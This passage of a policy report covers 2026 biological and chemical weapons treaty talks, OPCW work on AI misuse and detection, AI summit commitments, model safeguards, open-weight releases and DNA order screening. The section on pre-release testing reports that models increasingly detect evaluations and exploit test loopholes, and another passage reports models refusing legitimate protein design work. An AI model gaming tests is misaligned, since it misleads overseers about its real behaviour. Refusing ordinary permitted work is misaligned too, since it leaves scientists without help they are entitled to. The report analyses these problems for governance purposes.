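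The group met again in February 2026. The share of the text with formal or informal agreement rose from about 60% to 75% in a week, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Delegates still disagreed over the consensus rule, what the annual meetings could decide, and whether all verification measures had to be legally binding. The chair warned that the remaining parts might be the hardest.

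On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in informal talks, and the chair ended the meeting early. The next morning, 18 August, he announced that delegates had formally agreed on 90.6% of the text. By the end of the month the secretariat's figure was 93.5%, but that included text with only informal agreement, so it is hard to judge from the two figures how much progress delegates made after 18 August.

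These percentages measure how much of the text delegates had accepted, not how close they were to a deal. All agreement was provisional, and a state could withdraw its agreement if the whole report failed. A paragraph encouraging education takes up as much space as one on who can overrule the scientists, but the second is far harder to agree on.

### What Iran, Russia and the United States objected to

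Iran's main concern was access to technology. It wanted the report to mention Article X by name in a passage on trade, because it regards sanctions and refusals of export licences as obstacles to peaceful biology. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from 21 August, the United States replied that singling out Article X would unbalance the text, since other articles also matter, including the one against helping anyone acquire these weapons.

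This disagreement is decades old, but it could affect AI policy because a country might object to controls on biological design software for the same reason it objects to controls on fermenters.

Russia focused on who would have power over the new bodies. It wanted decisions made by consensus and as little authority as possible for the annual meetings of states parties. Under such rules, other countries can't impose anything on a government between review conferences, but any one of 189 countries can stop the scientists from taking up an urgent question.

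Russia has also limited what the annual meetings do. It objects to how observers take part, so states parties have not adopted rules of procedure, and the meetings since 2022 have done little except schedule other meetings. Governments that received an annual report on AI might therefore be unable to discuss it formally.

On 18 August Russia also withheld approval from several paragraphs on the science body, including some whose wording it had not objected to, until other states accepted a separate paragraph that it wanted. This is why formal agreement lagged behind informal agreement.

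The United States supported yearly scientific reports and declarations of interest but questioned references to legally binding verification. It alone opposed wording on fair geographical representation in the science body. That wording matters for AI because most leading AI companies are in a few countries, and governments elsewhere may not trust advice that comes only from those countries' experts.

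The United States also opposed letting donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund. CBW Events found the US reasons unclear. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the European Union could not.

Delegations also had shorter disputes, including one over how to refer to China's Tianjin guidelines for scientists. CBW Events reports that the vast majority of delegations supported the draft's general direction. It had earlier identified Iran and Russia as the two that objected in recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries had agreed a week before the August session to cooperate more closely on the Convention.

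### The session of December 2026

The tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Guterres told delegates by video that "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He said AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive capability more accessible. He asked delegates to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough staff and money.

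The evidence supports his point about institutions more firmly than his point about access. Trials show that chatbots help people plan, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners using models from mid-2025. After four years of talks, the Convention still had none of the bodies he asked for.

As of 7 December, delegates had not adopted the report. If they do, the 2027 review conference can set up the two mechanisms. Verification would take longer. Under the October 2025 draft, another working group would develop verification measures and report to the Eleventh Review Conference, unless states call a special conference sooner. CBW Events expects the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032. In August the chair suggested looking for parts of the report that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately.

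Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Governments might refuse to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately suggested working through the Geneva Protocol instead, where they could set up scientific advice for investigations of alleged attacks without negotiating a cooperation fund.

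Failure in December would not necessarily be final. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of work, so it passed the task to the following year's annual meeting, which did agree on one. That route looks less promising now that the annual meetings are in dispute. This year's annual meeting was due on 14–16 December and had to choose the dates of the review conference.

### The American proposal for AI verification

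In September 2025 Donald Trump surprised many specialists by offering to help enforce the Convention. He told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The effort was to include a meeting with world leaders, according to The Washington Times (2025).

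Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) concludes that the offer had little substance, although it seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Fluegel urges the Convention's members to spend less time on the proposal's details and more on using the political opening it created.

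Fluegel's advice makes sense as a way to start talks, but there is little sign that it has worked. Eleven months after the speech, American diplomats in Geneva were questioning the words "legally binding" in the text on verification. When the August session opened, it had only one working paper, from Iran, on attacks on medical and biological facilities. CBW Events' daily reports on that session do not mention an American plan for AI verification.

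The working group's draft would ask the future group on verification to consider how new science could improve existing methods or make new ones possible.

Such a system would need data from many sources. Scientific papers, satellite images and outbreak reports are partly public, but data on equipment sales and orders for made-to-order DNA are mostly private, and governments keep much of their biodefence work secret. The yearly reports to the Convention could provide a list of declared laboratories, but it would be incomplete and would leave out any sites a cheating government wanted to hide.

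An AI system that compared these sources would have few examples to learn from. Investigators have confirmed very few secret biological weapons programmes, and the largest, in the Soviet Union, left little of the digital data that a modern system would use. Biological material is also harder to track than nuclear material, because someone can grow a large amount of bacteria from a small sample.

The hardest part of the promise may be building a system that "everyone can trust." Russia and Iran are unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model trained on American intelligence. An international body could run the system, but governments would then have to share sensitive data with it. They would also need to know why the system had flagged a laboratory, because the laboratory's owner cannot respond to a high score alone.

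### What error rates would mean

As with the screening of trade records, even an accurate system would mostly flag the innocent if violations are rare. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the world has 10,000 laboratories capable of weapons work and five of them are breaking the ban. An AI system correctly flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

Correct alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

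False alerts: 9,995 × 0.02 = about 200

Share of alerts that are correct: 4.5 ÷ 204.4 = 2.2%

About 98% of alerts would concern laboratories that had done nothing wrong. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent laboratory in 2,200. If errors in different years were unrelated, a 2% yearly false-alert rate would give an innocent laboratory an 18% chance of at least one false alert in ten years.

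The 90% figure would be hard to establish because researchers might not find even ten suitable cases for testing the system. If they tested it on ten known violators and it caught nine, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The alerts could still help inspectors decide where to look. In the example, the system narrows 10,000 laboratories to about 204, including most of the violators. Suppose inspectors visit all 204, recognise 80% of the violators they see and wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent laboratories. On average, they would identify 3.6 violators and make two false accusations, so about 64% of their accusations would be right.

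That is a large improvement on 2.2%, but more than a third of the accusations would still be false, and the accused governments would need a way to contest them. The improvement comes from the visits, and the Convention has no inspectors to make them. An AI system could not verify much without an inspectorate or some other agreed way of checking its alerts.

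## The chemical weapons treaty and its review of AI

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who work for the OPCW in The Hague. Since the treaty took effect in 1997, they have checked the destruction of declared stockpiles and visited chemical plants. AI could make their job harder by helping someone find a poison that is not on any of the treaty's lists.

### A ban by purpose, inspections by list

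The Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts unless someone has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) also lists the other two parts of the definition, which are munitions designed to release such chemicals and equipment for using those munitions. A new poison designed with AI is therefore illegal as soon as someone makes it as a weapon in any of the 193 states parties. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

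A case from February 2026 shows how broad the ban is. Five European governments said their investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine is not on the treaty's lists, but Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He repeated this to the OPCW's governing council in March (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

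Routine inspections depend much more on the lists, which the treaty calls schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry uses more widely, including phosgene, a First World War chemical weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. States declare the plants that handle these chemicals above set amounts, and the OPCW inspects them. States also declare factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors visit some of these.

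A small laboratory making an unlisted poison could escape routine inspection because its government might have nothing to declare. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was illegal to use but not yet listed. States added agents of its type to Schedule 1 in 2020.

Inspectors can go beyond declared sites only if a government requests a challenge inspection, and none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Arias told the council that his staff could not act on their own initiative over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan and had received no sufficiently substantiated request.

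### From Berlin and Rabat to an expert group

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade, but the organisation's work on it sped up in 2024. That June, Germany's foreign ministry held a conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Arias gave the main speech and called for continuing discussion to ensure that AI helps arms control rather than undermining it. He announced an expert group on AI the following month.

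In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on how AI could help carry out the Convention. It drew 190 participants from 46 states parties. The conference stressed that every region should benefit from AI, according to an OPCW (2025) note on a later workshop.

The expert group began work on 1 January 2025, with 15 members from universities, industry and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. It met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. In March 2026 it published its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All the group's members supported the report's 16 recommendations.

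Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group's members confined themselves to science and left political questions to the director-general and governments. This probably made agreement easier, but it left open who would pay for the recommendations and what states would have to do.

### How the experts think misuse could work

The group's argument begins with retrosynthesis software, which plans how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to simpler ingredients. Given aspirin, for example, it might suggest starting from salicylic acid, which chemists can buy. AI versions learn from large databases of reactions and can propose routes with many steps.

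The OPCW group thinks planning software could replace part of a chemist's practical experience by suggesting routes, reagents and reaction conditions. Some suppliers barely check who their users are, and anyone can run the open-source programs on their own computer.

Automated laboratories could take over some of the physical work. In a cloud laboratory, the customer orders each experiment remotely, and in a self-driving laboratory, AI chooses each experiment based on the results of the last one. A customer who combined planning software with either kind of laboratory could, in principle, have a complex molecule made without touching any chemicals.

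This would change where the warning signs appear. Police and customs officers have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. A cloud laboratory buys its own supplies in bulk for many customers, so the only evidence of one customer's plan might be the instructions they send and the questions they ask the software.

However, a cloud laboratory is a risky place for an attacker to make a poison. The company that runs it can record every instruction, and its staff can stop the work. The finished product would also be in the company's building, so the attacker would have to steal it or persuade the company to ship it. A private automated laboratory would avoid these problems, but its owner would need money, space and someone able to maintain the robots.

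### What has happened and what the group projects

Chemists already use planning software in research and industry, and the group cites a RAND count of 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. The group projects that people will combine these tools to make weapons, but its discussion of misuse describes no case in which anyone has done so.

The group's main experimental evidence of misuse comes from Urbina and colleagues, who tested whether software could design toxic molecules, but not whether it could help an unskilled person make one. The group cites no trial that compared people's success at chemical synthesis with and without AI, so it has no chemical equivalent of Active Site's laboratory trial to show how much practical skill the software replaces.

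Some of the evidence about skill also comes from biology. The group cites a review of AI and synthetic biology to support its claim that AI may open advanced chemistry to people with little technical background. The effect in chemistry may be larger or smaller. If Richard Danzig is right that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, better recipes could help more than they do in biology, but a chemist who already has a recipe for sarin may gain little from another.

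The OPCW group says that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and it cites a review that found their safety and security problems manageable if people deal with them early. The case for monitoring these tools is strong, because they are spreading and monitoring them takes few resources, but the evidence does not yet justify treating AI as a proven route to chemical weapons.

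### Four recommendations on misuse

The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The Convention requires each state to apply the ban to people and companies on its territory, so only governments could make a software company check its users or report them. The OPCW can give advice and bring people together, and most of the group's recommendations on misuse stay within those limits.

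#### Watching automated laboratories

The group wants OPCW staff to follow the development of automated laboratories, talk to the companies and universities that build them, and run exercises based on real uses. This is practical while there are only a few providers, and it would cause few false alarms because the OPCW would be studying an industry rather than individual customers.

For the same reason, it would be unlikely to catch anyone. The OPCW has no right to read a cloud laboratory's orders, and it could not routinely inspect the building unless the company had to declare the site because of its chemicals or production. The benefit would come later, if OPCW staff learned enough to tell governments which safeguards work.

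#### A list of software vendors

The OPCW would also keep a current list of companies and projects that offer synthesis-planning software, with special attention to those that give anyone access without checks. Staff would contact them, explain the Convention and encourage safeguards. Vendors could ignore the advice, and any safeguards they added would not affect copies of open-source software that people had already downloaded.

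Publishing the list could also help attackers by saving them some searching for chemistry tools that do not check their users. The OPCW could avoid this by publishing general findings and keeping the names of the least protected services confidential.

#### Partnerships with developers and journals

The group recommends partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers. It builds on earlier work such as The Hague Ethical Guidelines, principles for responsible chemistry that the OPCW helped to develop.

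Partnerships could help well-meaning scientists avoid creating risks by accident, though they would not stop a determined attacker. A conference invitation prompted Urbina's team to think about misuse, and contact from the OPCW could do the same for other developers, perhaps before they release a tool. Journals could also ask authors about misuse before publication, although developers can publish software without a journal.

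#### Warning signs of misuse

The most ambitious of these proposals is a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse of AI. The group suggests four to start with, though each could also fit an ordinary chemist, and proposes workshops with experts from states parties to develop the indicators.

| Proposed indicator | Who could notice it | Innocent people who might trigger it |
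|---|---|---|
| Buying or making listed or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate reason | Suppliers, customs officers, police | Pesticide researchers whose reasons the supplier does not know |
| Unusual patterns of questions to synthesis software | The company running the software | Toxicologists, students, defence laboratories |
| Anonymous access for sensitive questions | The company running the software | Drug companies hiding their plans from competitors |
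| Rapid development of new precursors or intermediates | Software companies, cloud laboratories | Drug-discovery teams using automation |

The last indicator will become less useful as automation spreads, because developing new compounds quickly is one of the main reasons chemists buy these systems. The group wants to keep updating the list, but updates would help only if someone regularly checked which indicators still distinguished suspicious users from normal ones.

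False alarms would take up companies' time. If a synthesis-planning service had 100,000 users and its software flagged 1% of them each month, employees would have 1,000 alerts to check. At half an hour each, checking them would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. Even if one user really were planning an attack, 999 of the alerts might be false. A large company could hire enough staff for this, but a small one might stop checking properly.

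The list is meant for governments, but companies hold most of the digital evidence, so each government would need to decide when a company may or must pass on a customer's data. A user in one country might also run software hosted in a second and order experiments from a laboratory in a third. No government would then see the whole pattern unless they shared information.

The group also wants the indicators to cover accidents, such as an inexperienced chemist making something toxic by mistake. An on-screen warning would be enough for many accidents, but a suspected attacker may require a police investigation. If the list of indicators does not separate the two, police could end up investigating students who made a mistake.

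An OPCW list of warning signs would also be hard to keep secret. The US nuclear agency gave its warning signs for nuclear misuse to one company, Anthropic, but an OPCW list would go to authorities in many countries, perhaps including a government with a secret weapons programme. Anyone who saw it would know which behaviour to avoid. Broad categories are safer to share than exact rules but produce more false alarms.

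### How AI could help inspectors

The OPCW group's claims about paperwork are better supported. About 90 states submit declarations, which come in six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten. Staff enter all such data by hand, so much of the OPCW's information is difficult to search.

The group proposes an AI system that turns declarations into text, extracts the figures and stores them in a searchable database. People would check the results and make all the decisions. The system would keep each declaration exactly as the state sent it, including spelling mistakes and contradictions, because correcting an apparent error could erase evidence. The group based the design on the IAEA's work with AI on similar reports and recommends starting with a small trial.

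One early use of AI would be to compare the trade figures that countries declare. Suppose one country declares that it exported 12 tonnes of a listed chemical to a neighbour, and the neighbour declares that it imported nine. Software could flag the three-tonne difference almost immediately. The difference might be innocent, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, but an inspector would know what to ask about. The software could not detect a chemical that neither country had declared.

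AI may also help identify unfamiliar poisons. A mass spectrometer breaks a substance into charged fragments and measures them, and software compares the pattern with a library of known substances. This comparison fails if the substance is not in the library. AI can predict the patterns of molecules that nobody has made, or suggest which molecule produced a pattern.

This would be useful for the types of nerve agent that states added to Schedule 1 in 2020, because little public information exists about them. Predicted properties could give inspectors an early idea of whether their detectors and protective clothing would work. But a wrong prediction could put an inspector in danger or support a false accusation against a state. The group therefore wants the OPCW to test the models with the designated laboratories that analyse its samples, and to hold the models to the standards it already uses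 for verification.

The group also warns that someone could design a toxic molecule to fool an AI detector. It suggests combining instruments that measure different properties, because a substance that fools one is less likely to fool the others.

Training inspectors is a lower-risk use of AI, because a mistake in an exercise does little harm. The University of Vienna and an Italian non-profit have built simulated witnesses that respond to an inspector's tone and may give wrong answers to aggressive questions. Such exercises may be a good place for the OPCW to learn how reliable the technology is.

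### The danger of a catalogue of poisons

The group's most sensitive recommendation is to explore using AI to map molecules similar to known chemical weapons. Thousands of these may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. The software would predict how poisonous and stable they are, how easily they evaporate and how easily instruments could detect them. It could also search for new ways to make known agents from ingredients that the treaty does not list.

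This would help the OPCW prepare detectors and protective equipment before an attack. It could also show governments which chemicals to add to the schedules. The 2018 Salisbury attack is a good argument for this work, because investigators would have benefited from knowing more about the agent in advance.

The results would be dangerous if they leaked. A database of unlisted poisons, ranked by toxicity and difficulty of detection, would help a state weapons programme, especially if it also included ways to make them. It would be a more refined version of the list that Urbina and colleagues produced. The recommendation does not set out who should see the results or what the OPCW should do with them.

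The OPCW has rules to protect secrets and keeps sensitive data on computers without an internet connection. But a detection library is most useful when laboratories and emergency services around the world have it. The OPCW could share the predicted patterns without the molecules, but the software that suggests a molecule from its pattern might recover some of them.

It might be safer to predict these patterns only when inspectors have a suspicious sample. AI can do this far faster than older methods of calculation, so a standing catalogue may be unnecessary for analysing samples. Preparing detectors and treatments in advance would still require some predictions, but the OPCW could limit these to a few molecules. It could also keep the methods for making those molecules in a separate system, or not generate the methods at all.

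### The response since March 2026

Arias gave the report to states as a basis for discussion. When he addressed the council on 10 March, the Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt the report, and he then had to endorse it. The board's next session was scheduled for 5–8 May, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Adoption would make the report the board's official advice but would not bind any government.

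China has made the most visible offer of help. On 1 September it opened a four-day international workshop in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety. Xie Yuansheng, a vice-minister for industry, said China was ready to help develop AI "public goods" for the chemical weapons ban and to help developing countries improve their digital skills, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). The offer fits the expert group's proposal to pair countries that have advanced AI with countries that are starting to use it.

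The offer also raises a question about safeguards, because "public goods" usually means tools that anyone can use, and the group wants the OPCW to pay closest attention to freely available chemistry software that lacks user checks. Software for processing declarations would be much safer to share this way than software for designing molecules.

The OPCW also has to deal with more immediate problems than AI. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, delivered in March, raised Russia's use of prohibited chemicals, reports of chemical attacks in Sudan and the remains of Syria's weapons programme. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the Syrian programme, and OPCW staff had visited 20 locations in the previous year. At one military base, they found that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared.

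Money may also be an obstacle, because the group wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers and build several new systems. The United States and the European Union paid for much of the group's work, but *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. If American support for the AI work also ends, the OPCW will have to find other donors or take the money from its existing inspections.

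## Proposed controls on models, laboratories and exports

A person trying to make a weapon will probably deal with an AI company, a supplier or a customs office long before a treaty inspector hears about it. Governments, companies and scientists have proposed controls at each of these points. Controls on models and laboratories mainly hinder individuals and small groups, because a state can usually run its own models and laboratories. Export controls mainly target states.

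The scientific case for these controls is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio et al.) concludes that AI can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hold people back. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because they may impose useless rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof.

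The review covered evidence published before December 2025, so it did not include the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Those results leave much the same uncertainty.

### Testing models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it helps with weapons and compare the results with a capability threshold. If the model may have crossed the threshold, the developer can add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans of this kind in 2025. Most such plans are voluntary.

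Tests can miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so a good result may not predict how a model will behave with customers. Testers also tend to examine one model at a time, but an attacker could combine a chatbot with design tools and laboratory equipment.

Specialists from rival countries agree on some remedies. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of a dialogue that included Americans, Chinese and Russians. Fifteen organisations endorsed it, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It recommends that governments test models, robots and other tools in combination, and build their own teams to do it. It also warns testers not to make a dangerous substance just to confirm that a model's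 advice works.

The same organisations suggest that governments consider compulsory rules where competition stops companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. A company that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers to a competitor that does not. The endorsements show that specialists can agree across political divides, but do not bind any government.

A test also needs a threshold for judging its result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for studies of uplift together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Without an agreed threshold, two companies could get the same result and make opposite decisions, and each could say it had followed its own rules.

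### Promises from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have discussed such thresholds at four AI summits since 2023. The texts they adopted in 2024 were more specific about weapons than the earlier ones, but later texts did not mention weapons.

| Summit | Who agreed | What the text covers on weapons | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity, but no mention of weapons | Safety testing, and openness about plans to limit harmful abilities |
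| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies made separate promises | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Published thresholds, and no development or release if safeguards cannot keep risks below them |
| Paris, February 2025 | 62 states, the African Union and the EU, including China but not the United States or Britain | Not among its six priorities | AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy, in general terms |
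| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and two international bodies, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran | None | Voluntary measures led by industry |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), from the first summit, gives developers of the most advanced models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. Its general wording made it easier for the United States and China to agree, but gave developers little guidance on how much risk was too much.

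Ministers at Seoul agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, they planned to prepare proposals for shared thresholds before the Paris summit. Their definition left out nuclear weapons and any help to states. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

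The companies' promises at Seoul were stricter. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risks below them. Since each company chose its own thresholds, it could keep its promise by setting them very high.

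Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies included China's Zhipu. Zhipu therefore made a commitment on dangerous models even though the Chinese government had not signed the ministers' text. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later, with additions up to February 2025.

The Paris summit was the natural occasion to check these promises, but Bruun and colleagues report complaints that the programme gave companies no clear opportunity to describe their progress. Bengio discussed his safety report only at side events because the organisers had not invited him to present it in the official programme. France had widened the agenda to cover access to AI, jobs and the environment. Critics of the earlier summits welcomed this change because it made room for problems that AI was already causing,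 such as bias and energy use.

The United States and Britain refused to sign at Paris but endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations when the declaration came out, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92. The declaration describes its initiatives as voluntary and notes only that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

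Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the summits gradually moved from the extreme risks of advanced AI towards its practical effects. The host governments chose these agendas, so the summit texts are weak evidence of how worried governments are about weapons. France, for example, did not make weapons a priority at the Paris summit, but it raised the issue of biological and chemical expertise in the Security Council 19 months later.

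### European law and a British proposal

The European Union has turned part of this agenda into law through its AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Such risk includes making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. According to Bruun and colleagues, the code lists four risks that developers should assess by default: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

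By January 2026 most major Western AI companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, and no Chinese company had signed. A company that rejects the code must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it must show its compliance in some other way.

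The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues. It is too early to say how well they work. The Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a state's own weapons programme. It also exempts models developed only for scientific research, which may include many university design tools.

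On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use that position to negotiate an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's proposed contents.

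The compact is mainly about human control rather than weapons, but two of its ideas could help with both. Independent checks would reduce reliance on companies to test their own products. Governments could also learn from incident reports about attempted misuse that only the companies can see now, such as the rocket project in Yemen that Anthropic discovered.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. A common standard would make it harder for companies to move to the country with the weakest rules, but waiting for one makes British rules depend on other governments. The Greek news site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations,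 Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

### Refusals, monitoring and verified access

To limit misuse of released models, developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check what users ask and what the models write, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and ban some users. Bengio and colleagues report that these safeguards have become harder to get past, but that determined users still often succeed. Several layers work better than one because one layer may catch a request that another misses.

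Strict safeguards also block legitimate users. Several of the models that Cai and colleagues tested refused every protein design task, although protein design is a normal part of developing medicines. A company could relax its filters to help legitimate scientists, but this would also help anyone posing as one.

Verified access can reduce this conflict. The company checks who a user is and where they work, and gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions. Google DeepMind limits its protein design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers, and Anthropic makes organisations apply to use Mythos 5.2. Approval can also come with conditions, such as logging of everything the user does.

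Such checks work best against strangers with no scientific background and would be much less effective against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and he would have passed almost any check of his employer and qualifications. Someone could also evade the checks by stealing a real scientist's account.

The checks may also be unfair to researchers at small institutes in poor countries, who may wait weeks or never get an answer, while researchers at famous universities can prove their identity and purpose in minutes. Companies could reduce this problem by working with national science academies, which know their countries' researchers, but someone would have to pay for the checks.

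### Open-weight models

Refusals, monitoring and verified access depend on a company controlling its model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. A website can later delete its copy of the weights, which will discourage casual users, but other copies will remain.

Open-weight models also have large benefits. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can adapt them to languages that big companies neglect, and that a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another firm. Outside researchers can examine such models more thoroughly than closed ones. The case for publishing is strong for models too weak to be dangerous.

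Capable open-weight models now appear soon after comparable closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap on well-known tests at less than a year. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. If the gap in biology is also under a year, anyone has been able to download equally capable models since about the middle of 2026.

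Safeguards on closed models give only temporary protection. Even a few months can be useful if governments and companies use them to improve other controls, such as checks on DNA orders.

A common way to judge an open release is by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. This avoids blaming a new model for information that people can find in a library. But small increases compound. If each release raises the risk by 3%, which might seem acceptable, ten releases raise it by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

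#### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to make an open-weight model safer by removing dangerous material from the training data before training starts, so that nobody can restore the missing knowledge just by switching off a filter. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, removing the material can be ten times more effective than later safeguards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm, although it may also weaken useful abilities.

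The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that leads Raschka's comparison of open-weight models. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

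The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted its model to have.

Removal might work better for biological weapons, because facts about particular pathogens are easier to separate from general biology than hacking is from programming. The Kimi result does not test this. A strong model may still use general knowledge to work out some of what was removed, a doubt researchers have also raised about the genome model Evo.

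*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats these as research problems. It prioritizes shared filters for training data, which would help small developers who cannot afford their own biosecurity experts. It also calls for lasting ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models, and for tests of whether someone could easily put it back. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. It retrained them for misuse and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability.

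Design tools have fewer protections. A study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools fell into both groups.

Governments have not agreed to limit open releases. The INHR/CNAS recommendations only raise the question of when regulation might be appropriate, for example for models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The New Delhi declaration encourages open-source applications where appropriate. A ban by one country would have a limited effect, because people there could still download models published elsewhere.

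### Checking DNA orders

A biological design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until someone makes it, and many laboratories order the DNA they need from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If the software finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The company can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

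Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen orders and customers. In 2024 the United States began to tie screening to federal research funding, but in 2025 the next administration ordered a revision of the rules. Elsewhere, screening is mostly voluntary. A supplier that screens has to pay for software and staff, and may lose business to one that does not.

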